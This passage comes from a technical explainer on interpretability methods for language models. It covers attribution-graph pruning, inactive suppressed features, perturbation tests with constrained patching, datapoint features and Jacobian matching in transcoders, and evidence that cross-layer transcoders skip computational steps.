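| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by only 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default gives a graph that a person can read in one sitting, but on average 30% of the input to its important nodes comes from errors or removed nodes.

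Influence scores use the absolute values of edge weights, so a node that strongly inhibits others scores high and pruning tends to keep it. Setting negative edges to zero instead could cause pruning to remove the nodes that suppressed a competing answer.

For long prompts, researchers can use the same influence scores to decide which nodes to trace. They treat all nodes they haven't yet traced as errors, and stop after tracing a set number.

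The diagrams in Ameisen and colleagues' paper are much smaller than even the pruned graphs, which often contain hundreds of nodes. To draw the diagrams, the researchers selected the nodes they found most interesting and grouped similar features into "supernodes". They deliberately didn't calculate scores for these diagrams, which often omit features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that recognize a math problem. A completeness score of 0.70 therefore applies to a pruned graph and doesn't measure how much of the computation appears in a diagram drawn from it.

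### Features that something suppressed

Even a graph with no errors and no pruning can omit the main reason for an answer. Each node represents an active feature, but sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature was inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their study of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. The model has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar people and for questions with known answers. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, it matters that the "can't answer" features stay inactive. Explaining a hallucination, in which a model makes up an answer instead of declining to give one, also requires finding out what kept these features inactive.

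An attribution graph omits inhibition that is strong enough to turn a feature off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wording of a question contributes 3 to the preactivation of a "can't answer" feature, and a feature for familiar people contributes −5. The preactivation is −2, which is below the threshold, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and has no node. The edge of −5 is also missing, because it has no target. If the feature for familiar people had contributed −1 instead, the "can't answer" feature might have stayed active, and the graph would then have shown the inhibition as a negative edge.

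The completeness and replacement scores don't detect this problem, since they only cover the inputs of nodes in the graph. With a perfect transcoder, both scores for the Michael Jordan question would be 1, but the graph would still not explain why the model didn't decline to answer.

A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Its incoming edges still add up to its preactivation, but its outgoing edges are all zero. Its influence on the output is therefore also zero, and the usual pruning would remove it. To see what the feature would have done, the researcher needs a prompt on which it is active.

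Knowing which feature to add is harder. Nearly all of the millions of features in Haiku's CLT are inactive on any given token. Most are unrelated to the prompt, so their inactivity needs no explanation. The interesting ones are those that would have been active if something about the prompt had been different.

Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about a familiar person, Michael Jordan, and one about an unfamiliar person, "Michael Batkin". They concentrated on the features that were active on at least one of the two prompts. In the invented example, the feature for familiar people is inactive on the Batkin prompt, so the "can't answer" feature has a preactivation of 3 and can become active. The researcher then adds the "can't answer" feature to the analysis of the Jordan prompt, where its incoming edges show what suppressed it.

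The researchers expect such pairs of prompts to be important for many future circuit analyses. But a pair reveals only the features that respond to the difference between its two prompts. If the second prompt had named another famous athlete, the "can't answer" features would probably have been inactive on both, and the comparison would have missed them. Researchers therefore have to guess in advance what kind of difference matters, which sacrifices some of the advantage of being able to explore attribution graphs without starting from a hypothesis.

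As a more automatic alternative, the researchers suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features become active. They describe these as "one ablation away" from being active. This method would find the "can't answer" feature in the example, because removing the feature for familiar people raises its preactivation from −2 to 3. It would miss a feature that has more than one strong suppressor. If a feature for questions with known answers also contributed −5, the preactivation would be −7, and removing either suppressor would only raise it to −2. Finding the feature would then require removing both at once, and the number of pairs to test grows with the square of the number of active features.

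## Testing the graph against the original model

To test whether the original model uses a graph's features in the way the graph shows, researchers have to change something in the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts. The completeness and replacement scores don't test this, and neither does the exact match on the prompt, because the error terms guarantee that match.

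### Matching outputs and matching steps

A replacement is mechanistically faithful to the degree that it computes its results by the same steps as the original. Reconstruction accuracy, by contrast, measures only how close the transcoder's outputs are to the MLP's on ordinary text. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps.

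A transcoder has to describe how an MLP computes its output, as well as what that output contains. It can have readable features and a low error but still compute the output differently from the MLP. Sparse autoencoders don't have this problem because they only describe what an activation vector contains, and they do that accurately if their features are readable and add up to the vector.

Olah sees a limit to how far a transcoder can diverge from the original model, because it has to predict the correct result after every layer using a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have identical memory contents after every operation would probably be the same program. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explicitly train their transcoders for faithfulness.

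A graph can also faithfully show a mechanism that isn't necessary for the model's answer. If two parts of a model each suffice for an answer, removing one may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model normally uses both. Ameisen and colleagues often see several mechanisms contribute in parallel like this, so they compare the effects of a change to the model with the graph's predictions instead of only checking whether the output stays the same.

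### Changing a feature in the original model

The original model has no transcoder features, so a researcher changes one by editing the MLP outputs. Suppose a feature has activation a and decoder vector f_dec^ℓ for layer ℓ. To multiply its activation by M, the researcher replaces the MLP output y^ℓ with

y^ℓ + (M − 1) a f_dec^ℓ

Setting the multiplier M to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses its contribution. One edit is enough for a feature in a per-layer transcoder (PLT), but a feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is harder to edit because it writes to many layers.

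Running the original model and adding the change to a feature's output at each layer can count the same effect twice. Suppose a layer-1 feature contributes 1 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and the original layer-3 MLP produces its share only because it reads what layer 2 wrote. To add the feature, a researcher puts 1 into the residual stream at layer 2. The layer-3 MLP reads this and adds 1, and then the researcher adds another 1 at layer 3. The stream has gained 3, although the feature accounts for only 2. Over many layers the excess can become large.

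Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the edited MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers in advance and force the model to use them. In the example, the layer-3 MLP can't add its own response because its output is fixed at the recorded value plus 1, so the stream gains 2. MLPs after this range run normally.

A short range leaves out some of what the feature writes, but ending the range at a later layer overwrites more of the model's own response. If the range extended to the final layer, it would fix every MLP output, and the experiment would no longer test how the model responds.

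The alternative is iterative patching, in which the researcher changes a feature, recalculates the later features in the range, and inserts the resulting residual stream into the original model. This captures all of the feature's effects within the range, but only as the replacement model predicts them. Errors can also cascade, because each step encodes and decodes the stream again. Constrained patching is therefore better for checking a graph.

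In their perturbation experiments, the researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values from the unchanged prompt. This matches the assumption behind the graph, but a successful test doesn't show how the model would respond if its attention could change. The multiple-choice question about World War II is an extreme case. Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention keeps Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from changing, so this kind of experiment would miss the main effect of the "correct answer" features.

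### Why direct edges are almost always confirmed

Constrained patching has an awkward consequence for direct edges. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a layer-1 source with activation 2 has decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) for layers 1 and 2. The target in layer 3 has encoder vector (1, −1), and the edge weight is 4.

To remove the source, a researcher subtracts (2, 0) from the MLP output at layer 1 and (1, −1) at layer 2. The target's input changes by (−3, 1), and the inner product of this with (1, −1) is −4, the change expected from the edge weight. But the result would be −4 even if the original layer-2 MLP did not respond to the source, because the researcher subtracted the same vectors that were used to compute the edge weight.

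Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with frozen attention are almost bound to confirm direct edges, and are guaranteed to when the patch extends to the target's own layer. The indirect effects, which they call knock-on effects, are more informative. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a token. Inhibiting A is almost certain to lower B, but whether C and the token's probability also fall depends on the original MLPs, which might respond differently from the transcoder.

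A shorter patch can also make testing a direct edge between CLT features more informative. If the researcher edits only layer 1 in the example, the edit itself lowers the target's preactivation by 2. The preactivation falls by the other 2 only if the original layer-2 MLP responds to the missing signal as the source's second decoder vector predicts.

### Tests of particular graphs

The addition graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, so it makes clear predictions about how changing some features will affect others. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, including the "6 plus 9" features and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The features for sums around 92 stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the paths for size and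 left the last-digit path alone. A general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce both patterns.

The effect on the answer is suggestive but less consistent. With the "ends in 6" features reversed, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

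The results on the 18-layer model were broadly similar. In the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features strongly affected the output "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other group, as one would expect from two parallel paths. In the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA".

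The acronym graph also predicts where a patch should work best. The features for "Analytics" influence "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and later. The researchers therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off when the patch ended just before layer 13 and to shrink when it extended further, because a longer patch overwrites the MLP outputs that carry the indirect effects.

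These tests are encouraging, but the researchers call the degree of validation very coarse. They usually changed a whole group of similar features at once and checked whether other groups went up or down. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the effects look stronger than they would be at a layer fixed in advance. In principle, a graph predicts much finer detail, including how changing any one feature at any layer would affect any other.

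### Why removing a feature is often not enough

To change the model's output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original activation rather than to zero. Reversing a feature's activation changes the MLP outputs twice as much as setting it to zero. When they turned on an inactive feature, they often set its activation well above its usual level.

An experiment probably captures only part of a mechanism, even when the graph has identified the mechanism correctly. One reason is that constrained patching changes what a feature writes only up to the last layer of the patched range, which makes the feature's entire effect hard to measure. A graph also often contains many features with similar roles, each supplying only part of the signal. If the experiment changed only some of these features, the others would still supply their part.

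The acronym graph shows how much the required strength can vary. Reversing the single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on "DAG". The group that promotes "D" as the first letter contains six features, and the "A" feature affects the output only indirectly, through the features that promote "DA". Setting the "A" feature to −5 times its original activation did change the output.

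Reversing a feature makes the size of the resulting effects hard to interpret. A JumpReLU feature can't have a negative activation, so reversing it puts the model into a state that the transcoder never produces. If an effect only appears at −5, the experiment supports the direction of the influence in the graph but gives little evidence of its normal strength.

Negative multiples aren't always necessary. In the Qwen-3 experiments on planning, which used per-layer transcoders, setting the planned word's features to zero was enough.

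### Predicting the effect of removing any feature

To test graphs on more than a few well-chosen examples, Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching to remove every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. They measured how much each removal changed the model's output probabilities and compared this with three predictors. Influence, which adds up all of a feature's paths to the output, predicted the changes best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation alone. The graph's multi-step paths therefore contain information about the original model that direct edges lack.

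They then tested influence between pairs of features. They removed each source feature over three layers, starting with its own, and recorded the change in later features' activations as a share of their original values. The Spearman correlation between a source's influence on a target in the graph and the measured change was 0.72, averaged over the 20 prompts. This statistic compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

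The scatter plots for three of the paper's examples show relatively few influential features that had no effect when removed, and few pairs with low influence but a large effect. Many influential features would have had no effect if inactive parts of the model had become active and compensated for each missing feature.

Even so, a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation in the rankings (0.72² is 0.52). Influence has no sign, and the researchers took the absolute value of each change, so a graph that showed promotion where the original model had inhibition could still score well. Many of the pairs presumably have direct edges, which constrained patching tends to confirm automatically. The choice of three layers was also arbitrary. Such details can affect results like these, and the researchers cite Miller and others, who found that existing faithfulness measures are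 highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how one removes components.

### Perturbing both models

The most demanding test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare everything that follows. Ameisen and colleagues changed the residual stream at a single token position in three ways: adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, or altering a feature in an earlier layer. They consider altering an earlier feature the most realistic. A random direction may have little effect on anything, and the replacement model is more sensitive to encoder vectors than to any other directions.

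At each layer after the perturbation, the researchers subtracted the unperturbed run's activations from the perturbed run's, which gave one vector of changes for each model. They compared the two vectors by mean squared error and by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They froze the attention patterns in both models. The replacement model could activate features that had been inactive on the prompt, so the test covers responses that the attribution graph doesn't contain.

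One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. Suppose that normalizing means dividing by the squared length of the original model's change. Then, for a single pair of vectors with cosine similarity c,

error = r² − 2rc + 1

where r is the length of the replacement's change divided by the length of the original's. With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is exactly 0.4. Averages over many perturbations needn't obey this formula, but the two figures fit a replacement that gets the size of the change about right and the direction wrong by 37 degrees.

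The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer. The direction got worse gradually, while the errors in magnitude could become what the researchers called "catastrophic". By the formula, if the direction stayed at c = 0.8 but the replacement's change were twice as long as the original's, the error would be 1.8, compared with 1 for predicting no change at all.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause much of the error in magnitude. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides the stream by twice as much before the next layer receives it, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model still uses the old denominator, so the next layer receives a signal twice as strong, and its response may enlarge the stream again. This would explain why the directions can still agree fairly well when the magnitudes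 don't. The researchers don't report a test with unfrozen denominators.

Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but they didn't match the original model's responses any better. The agreement in direction was largely the same for all sizes and slightly worse for the largest, and the errors in magnitude were worse for larger CLTs. A researcher who chose a CLT only by its reconstruction error could end up with one that responds less like the original model.

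Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had cosine similarities broadly similar to those of CLTs, and their normalized error was lower one layer after the change. After several layers, however, errors grew slightly faster in the largest PLT replacement models. The researchers suggest that CLTs may benefit from their shorter paths.

The tests on addition and acronyms could succeed despite the decline over many layers because they were much less demanding. Confirming that reversing the "ends in 6" features weakens the last-digit path only requires a few groups of features in the model to change in the right direction. The researchers conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but much less able to predict effects many layers downstream.

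### A transcoder that memorizes an input

These measurements show that the models respond differently, but not what the transcoder learned instead of the original computation. Olah constructs a case in which one can see it. The original model is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder then learns to predict y from x. Most inputs are sparse, with each number either zero or drawn at random between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the two features per number that the original model uses.

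Olah then repeated one special input in the training data, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognizes p as a whole and outputs p:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

He calls this a datapoint feature. The features for the first three numbers also shifted so they were no longer active on p. The original model doesn't treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorized something the original hadn't.

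The sparsity penalty makes memorizing p worthwhile, because a faithful transcoder needs three active features to reconstruct p and a datapoint feature does it alone. Olah found that the amount of memorization depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strongly training penalized active features, so there is no reason to memorize if either is zero.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so its output is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which matches the original model's output exactly. If the first number is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the original model's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), while the datapoint feature's becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, …). A graph would show all three inputs contributing to all three outputs, although each output in the original model depends on only one input.

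This is a per-layer transcoder, so unfaithfulness can occur without features that write across layers. Larger dictionaries responded less faithfully in the 18-layer model. One reason might be that they have more room for special-case features, but neither paper tests this.

### Training on slopes as well as outputs

The two mechanisms agree on p and differ in how they respond to small changes around it. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, captures this difference. For the first three numbers at p, the Jacobians in the example are:

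| | Original layer | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6, even though the reconstruction error on p is zero. It would also penalize the earlier transcoder feature that copied only one source of a two-source neuron.

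Calculating full Jacobians for a large model would take an enormous amount of compute. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and penalizes the difference between the results. On average, this gives the same penalty as comparing the full Jacobians, up to a constant factor, and it takes little compute with backpropagation.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three numbers in p remained slightly rotated, so the transcoder still wasn't a perfect copy of the original.

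A transcoder could also make its Jacobian look right by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. A penalty on total activation adds little loss for such features. A tanh penalty, like the one used to train CLTs, makes this harder because it penalizes weakly active features more.

A perfect match to the original model's Jacobian may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian should contain one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones caused by the sharing. A transcoder that reproduced the weak components would copy side effects of superposition.

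Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The work shows that unfaithfulness can arise in a very simple setting and that a remedy can work there, but it leaves open how common datapoint features are in transcoders for language models and whether matching Jacobians would remove them.

### Comparisons with known circuits

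The mechanism in the absolute-value model is known in advance. A mechanism is also known for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a CLT would find this mechanism.

The CLT had about 590,000 features, with an average of 79 active per token. Goodfire built the attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. For each selected feature, the team varied the starting year and calculated how strongly the feature promoted each possible ending year.

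Several influential features promoted later years, but less cleanly than the neurons. The strongest input to the output "18" was a layer-8 feature whose top example texts contain later years among many dates. On the test prompts, however, it mainly promoted numbers above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, and could promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a special case than a general comparison.

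Other features had no obvious counterpart in the known circuit. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and the texts that activated it most strongly included contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. Another promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

These differences could mean that the CLT computes the answer differently from GPT-2, but they could also have other causes. Goodfire selected features using a single prompt and suggests that combining several might have produced a cleaner circuit. The analysis also considers each feature's direct effect on the output separately, so it misses effects that depend on other features. Goodfire reports no experiments that changed these features in GPT-2. The comparison therefore shows that a CLT can find relevant features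 without a hypothesis, but not whether GPT-2 uses them as the graph suggests.

Researchers can make a stricter comparison when they design the model themselves. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) does this with a toy model of Boolean logic and reports that a CLT can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single-step circuits that behaves the same way.

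## Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps the model takes

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges features by design, and it is not always clear whether the merged features were separate steps in the original model. For example, in the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then keep reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original model has them, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

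Georg Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training pushes CLTs towards skipping steps the model takes. CLT features can write directly to any later layer, so a CLT can do in one step what the model does in several. An extra decoder vector for a feature that is already active adds very little to the training loss, while an extra active feature adds much more. The loss does not reward the CLT for keeping the model's intermediate steps, so training will tend to produce a shortcut if it predicts the MLP outputs equally well.

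### Joint computation and two-step circuits

Merging is harmless if several layers compute one feature jointly, without needing each other's results. In a two-step circuit, one layer computes an intermediate feature, and a later layer uses it to compute something else.

Lange and colleagues suggest two ways to tell these cases apart. The simpler one is to compare the directions in which the two layers write. If they are roughly perpendicular, the later layer isn't just adding more of the same feature. The better test is to stop the later layer from reading what the early layer wrote, while leaving everything else in place. This should break a two-step circuit but not joint computation. Deleting a neuron is not enough, because that can damage either kind of computation.

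Amplification partly fits both categories. A layer that strengthens "Copenhagen" writes in the same direction as the layers before it, so by the first test they would all share one feature. But the layer also depends on what the earlier layers wrote, and cutting that connection would stop the amplification, possibly leaving the signal too weak for later layers to use. The two tests can therefore give different results for chains like the one for "Copenhagen", which CLTs are supposed to simplify.

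### A circuit with two known steps

To show that a CLT can skip a step, Lange and colleagues built a toy model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. The researchers set its weights by hand, so they know exactly which steps it takes.

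The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, then a − b = 2 and e = 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the model has no superposition.

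The researchers recorded the MLP inputs and outputs for all 16 possible inputs and trained a CLT with 32 features per layer, along with PLTs for comparison. Both kinds of transcoder reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The PLTs kept the two steps, with layer-1 features that read only e, f, g and h and were active only when the whole expression was true.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in layer 1 on any input. The layer-0 features wrote the value of i using their decoder vectors for layer 1. Eight of these features were active on at least one input, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the input combinations that make the expression true. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the intermediate values that should be zero. Each input that made the expression true activated one feature, and each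 input that made it false activated two or three.

A graph from this CLT would connect the inputs directly to i and show no influence from the XOR results, although i depends entirely on those results in the original model. Without them, the layer 1 neuron computes ReLU(0 − 1), which is 0 for every input.

A cleaner version of the shortcut shows why one step is enough. The feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

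is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three more features with different signs cover the remaining true combinations, and the sum of all four is i.

Lookup tables get large quickly. For ten XORs joined by AND, the two-step circuit needs 21 neurons, while a table with one feature for each combination of inputs that makes the result true needs 1,024. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, which would force a CLT to represent more of the intermediate steps. Their toy model, with only 16 inputs, may not represent language models well.

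### Why training favors the shortcut

Training penalizes active features rather than the total number of features, so the size of the table matters less. A table of 1,024 features with one active at a time adds no more to the sparsity penalty than a single feature that is always active at the same strength.

Some layer-0 features have to be active in any case, because the CLT must reconstruct the output of layer 0. Once they are active, they can write to later layers cheaply. The penalty joins a feature's decoder vectors before measuring them and then applies tanh, so each additional vector costs less than the one before. With an activation of 1, decoder vectors of length 1 and the tanh coefficient c set to 1, the costs are:

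| Addition to the CLT | Increase in the penalty |
|---|---|
| A new active feature in a later layer | 0.76λ |
| A second decoder vector for an active feature | 0.13λ |
| A tenth decoder vector for an active feature | 0.001λ |

A TopK CLT does not penalize additional decoder vectors. In either case, the CLT can make do with one fewer active feature if an earlier one predicts the later layer's output.

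This argument shows that training favors skipping steps when the transcoder can do so accurately. How often that happens in a language model depends on how many of the model's multi-step computations have good one-step approximations, which neither the loss nor the toy model can show.

### Where the active features are

If CLTs move computation into early layers, their early layers should have more active features than their later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. PLTs trained on all layers at once, with an otherwise identical setup, had similar numbers in every layer. The difference therefore seems to come from the cross-layer decoder vectors rather than from GPT-2's activations.

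However, a CLT that works as intended would also produce this pattern. If a concept persists through ten layers, one early CLT feature can replace ten PLT features, leaving fewer active features in the later layers even if the CLT hasn't skipped any step. The uneven counts therefore show that early features help reconstruct later layers' outputs, but not whether they replace a step the model computed separately.

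The pattern was different in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method selects the 360 strongest features for each token from all layers together, so the number per layer can vary. Layer 16 had the most, with an average of 14.4, and the last layer had only 0.9. In a JumpReLU CLT, the number of active features per layer varied much more, from 1.35 to 28.49, but it also peaked in layer 16.

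The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. With exactly ten features per layer, the CLT failed to explain over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19, compared with about 5–12% in the first few layers. Most of the features therefore went to the layers that were harder to reconstruct, which does not fit well with a general collapse into layer 0. The exceptions were layer 3, which received 13.8 features, more than its low error would suggest, and the last layers, which received very few. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the ability of early features to write to later layers efficiently, and cite Lange and colleagues for the idea.

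Lange and colleagues also looked at attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They added up the positive edge weights by the layer of the source feature and calculated how much of the contribution to the top output came from each layer. With PLTs, the cumulative contribution grew roughly evenly with depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from features in layers 0 and 1. (Their text describes 60 prompts, while a figure caption says 45.)

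Part of this result follows from how CLT graphs assign credit. If a layer-1 feature has a decoder vector for layer 20, the graph attributes everything the feature writes there to layer 1. A PLT graph would attribute the same signal to a feature in layer 20. The two dictionaries also came from different groups, so differences in training may have contributed. The researchers call their evidence from language models preliminary.

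### Two explanations of a memorized license

The MIT License, a short software license that appears in many code repositories, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%. Lange and colleagues built graphs for this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". The features for forms of "sell" receive input from features for software licenses and the phrase "and/or", as well as directly from words in the license. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model gets much of the answer from general grammar and corrects the result with a smaller memorized part.

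The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that is active at the commas in this particular list. But these connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The graph has no counterpart to the features for lists of present-tense verbs. Judging by this graph, the model appears to have simply memorized the text.

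These explanations imply different results on new text, so the researchers tested whether the verb features work outside the license. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the 20 verb prompts and on none of the controls. When the researchers changed the strength of two of these features, in layers 22 and 25, the model continued the license with "selling" instead of "sell". On a license they had invented, the same change made the model favor words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

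This is good evidence that the features are general and that their directions affect the verb form, but weaker evidence that the model normally arrives at "sell" through them. An edit in layer 22 can change the verb form even if the original model's preference for "sell" came from somewhere else. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate step would be an artifact of the PLTs.

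Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) aren't a reliable standard for judging whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how closely the Jacobians of several PLTs for Gemma 3 match those of the original MLPs. In late layers, the PLTs scored 0.1–0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLPs' own neurons. The license graphs come from Gemma 2, but their relevant features are also in late layers.

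One reader of the paper objected that the case might show only that this CLT missed one feature. Lange replied that the loss favors CLTs that miss features in the middle layers, and said that the team was working on more cases. Until there are more, the claim that this was more than an accident rests mostly on the argument about the loss. Lange also said that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which the team couldn't explain. If CLTs are biased towards lookup tables, they should do best on memorized text.

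### Whether matching every answer is enough

Another reader suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than +1 and −1. If the CLT's outputs then differed from the original model's, its shortcut would clearly matter for predicting behavior. If they matched, the reader saw less reason to worry about the missing step.

Lange liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two programs can multiply any numbers correctly while taking different steps. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

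The suggested test could miss the problem, because the clean four-feature shortcut gives exactly the same i as the original model for any inputs between −1 and 1. Outside that range the two can differ. With a = b = 0, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. The trained CLT uses messier features, so it might differ from the original on less extreme inputs.

The shortcut can also fail on a familiar input if someone changes a value inside the model. Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false, so that e, g and i are all 1. If a researcher sets e to 0 before layer 1 reads it, i falls to 0 in the original model. In the CLT, i stays at 1 because no active layer-1 feature responds to e. The missing step matters in practice because researchers use graphs to predict what such edits will do.

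Removing a CLT feature, the usual test, would not reveal the problem. On a true input, the one active feature writes to e, g and i. Subtracting only what it writes to layer 0 removes the values that the original layer-1 neuron needs, so i falls as the graph predicts. To find the shortcut, the researcher has to change only one intermediate value or cut the connection between the layers.

Doing this in a language model requires knowing which intermediate value to change. Lange and colleagues suggest first looking for warning signs, such as a layer with active neurons but no active CLT features, or an intermediate neuron that affects the output but has no counterpart in the graph. Barez and colleagues list how to reliably detect unfaithful CLT explanations as an open question.

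### The case for merging anyway

PLTs avoid this shortcut because their features can't write to later layers, but their long chains of features break more easily. Ameisen and colleagues list shorter paths and a lower risk of broken chains among the advantages of CLTs.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* argues that when the same concept appears in several layers of a PLT graph, a reader can't easily tell whether a later feature is new or only carries an earlier one forward. A CLT can represent the carried signal as one feature, which makes new features easier to spot. Lange and colleagues see the reverse problem in CLTs, where a feature that truly persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look the same as a shortcut past the steps in between.

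A step that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skips is harder to notice than one that a per-layer transcoder (PLT) fails to reproduce. The PLT's missing output appears in the graph as an error node, so the researcher can see that something is missing. If a CLT skips a step but still predicts the output correctly, there is no error, and the graph's replacement score may even rise.

The perturbation tests on the 18-layer model give some support to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had lower error one layer after the change, but otherwise they didn't follow the original model's responses much better than CLTs did. They should have if skipped steps were a major source of error. However, these tests measured overall responses, so they could have missed a few skipped steps that matter for a particular explanation.

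### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to measure each decoder vector separately and add up the lengths. Nine vectors of length 1 would then count as 9 instead of 3, as they would if they belonged to nine separate features. The researchers hadn't trained a CLT this way when they proposed it.

A commenter who tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported informally, without published figures, that it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers. The decoder vectors varied more in length, which made it harder to choose the coefficient inside the tanh. The shape of the penalty probably explains the small effect. If the sum stays inside the tanh, a feature with nine decoder vectors has a penalty of tanh(9) λ, or about 1.0λ, while nine separate features have a total penalty of about 6.9λ. The tanh therefore cancels most of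 the intended change unless its coefficient is small. Applying the tanh to each decoder vector separately and then summing would make both penalties 6.9λ.

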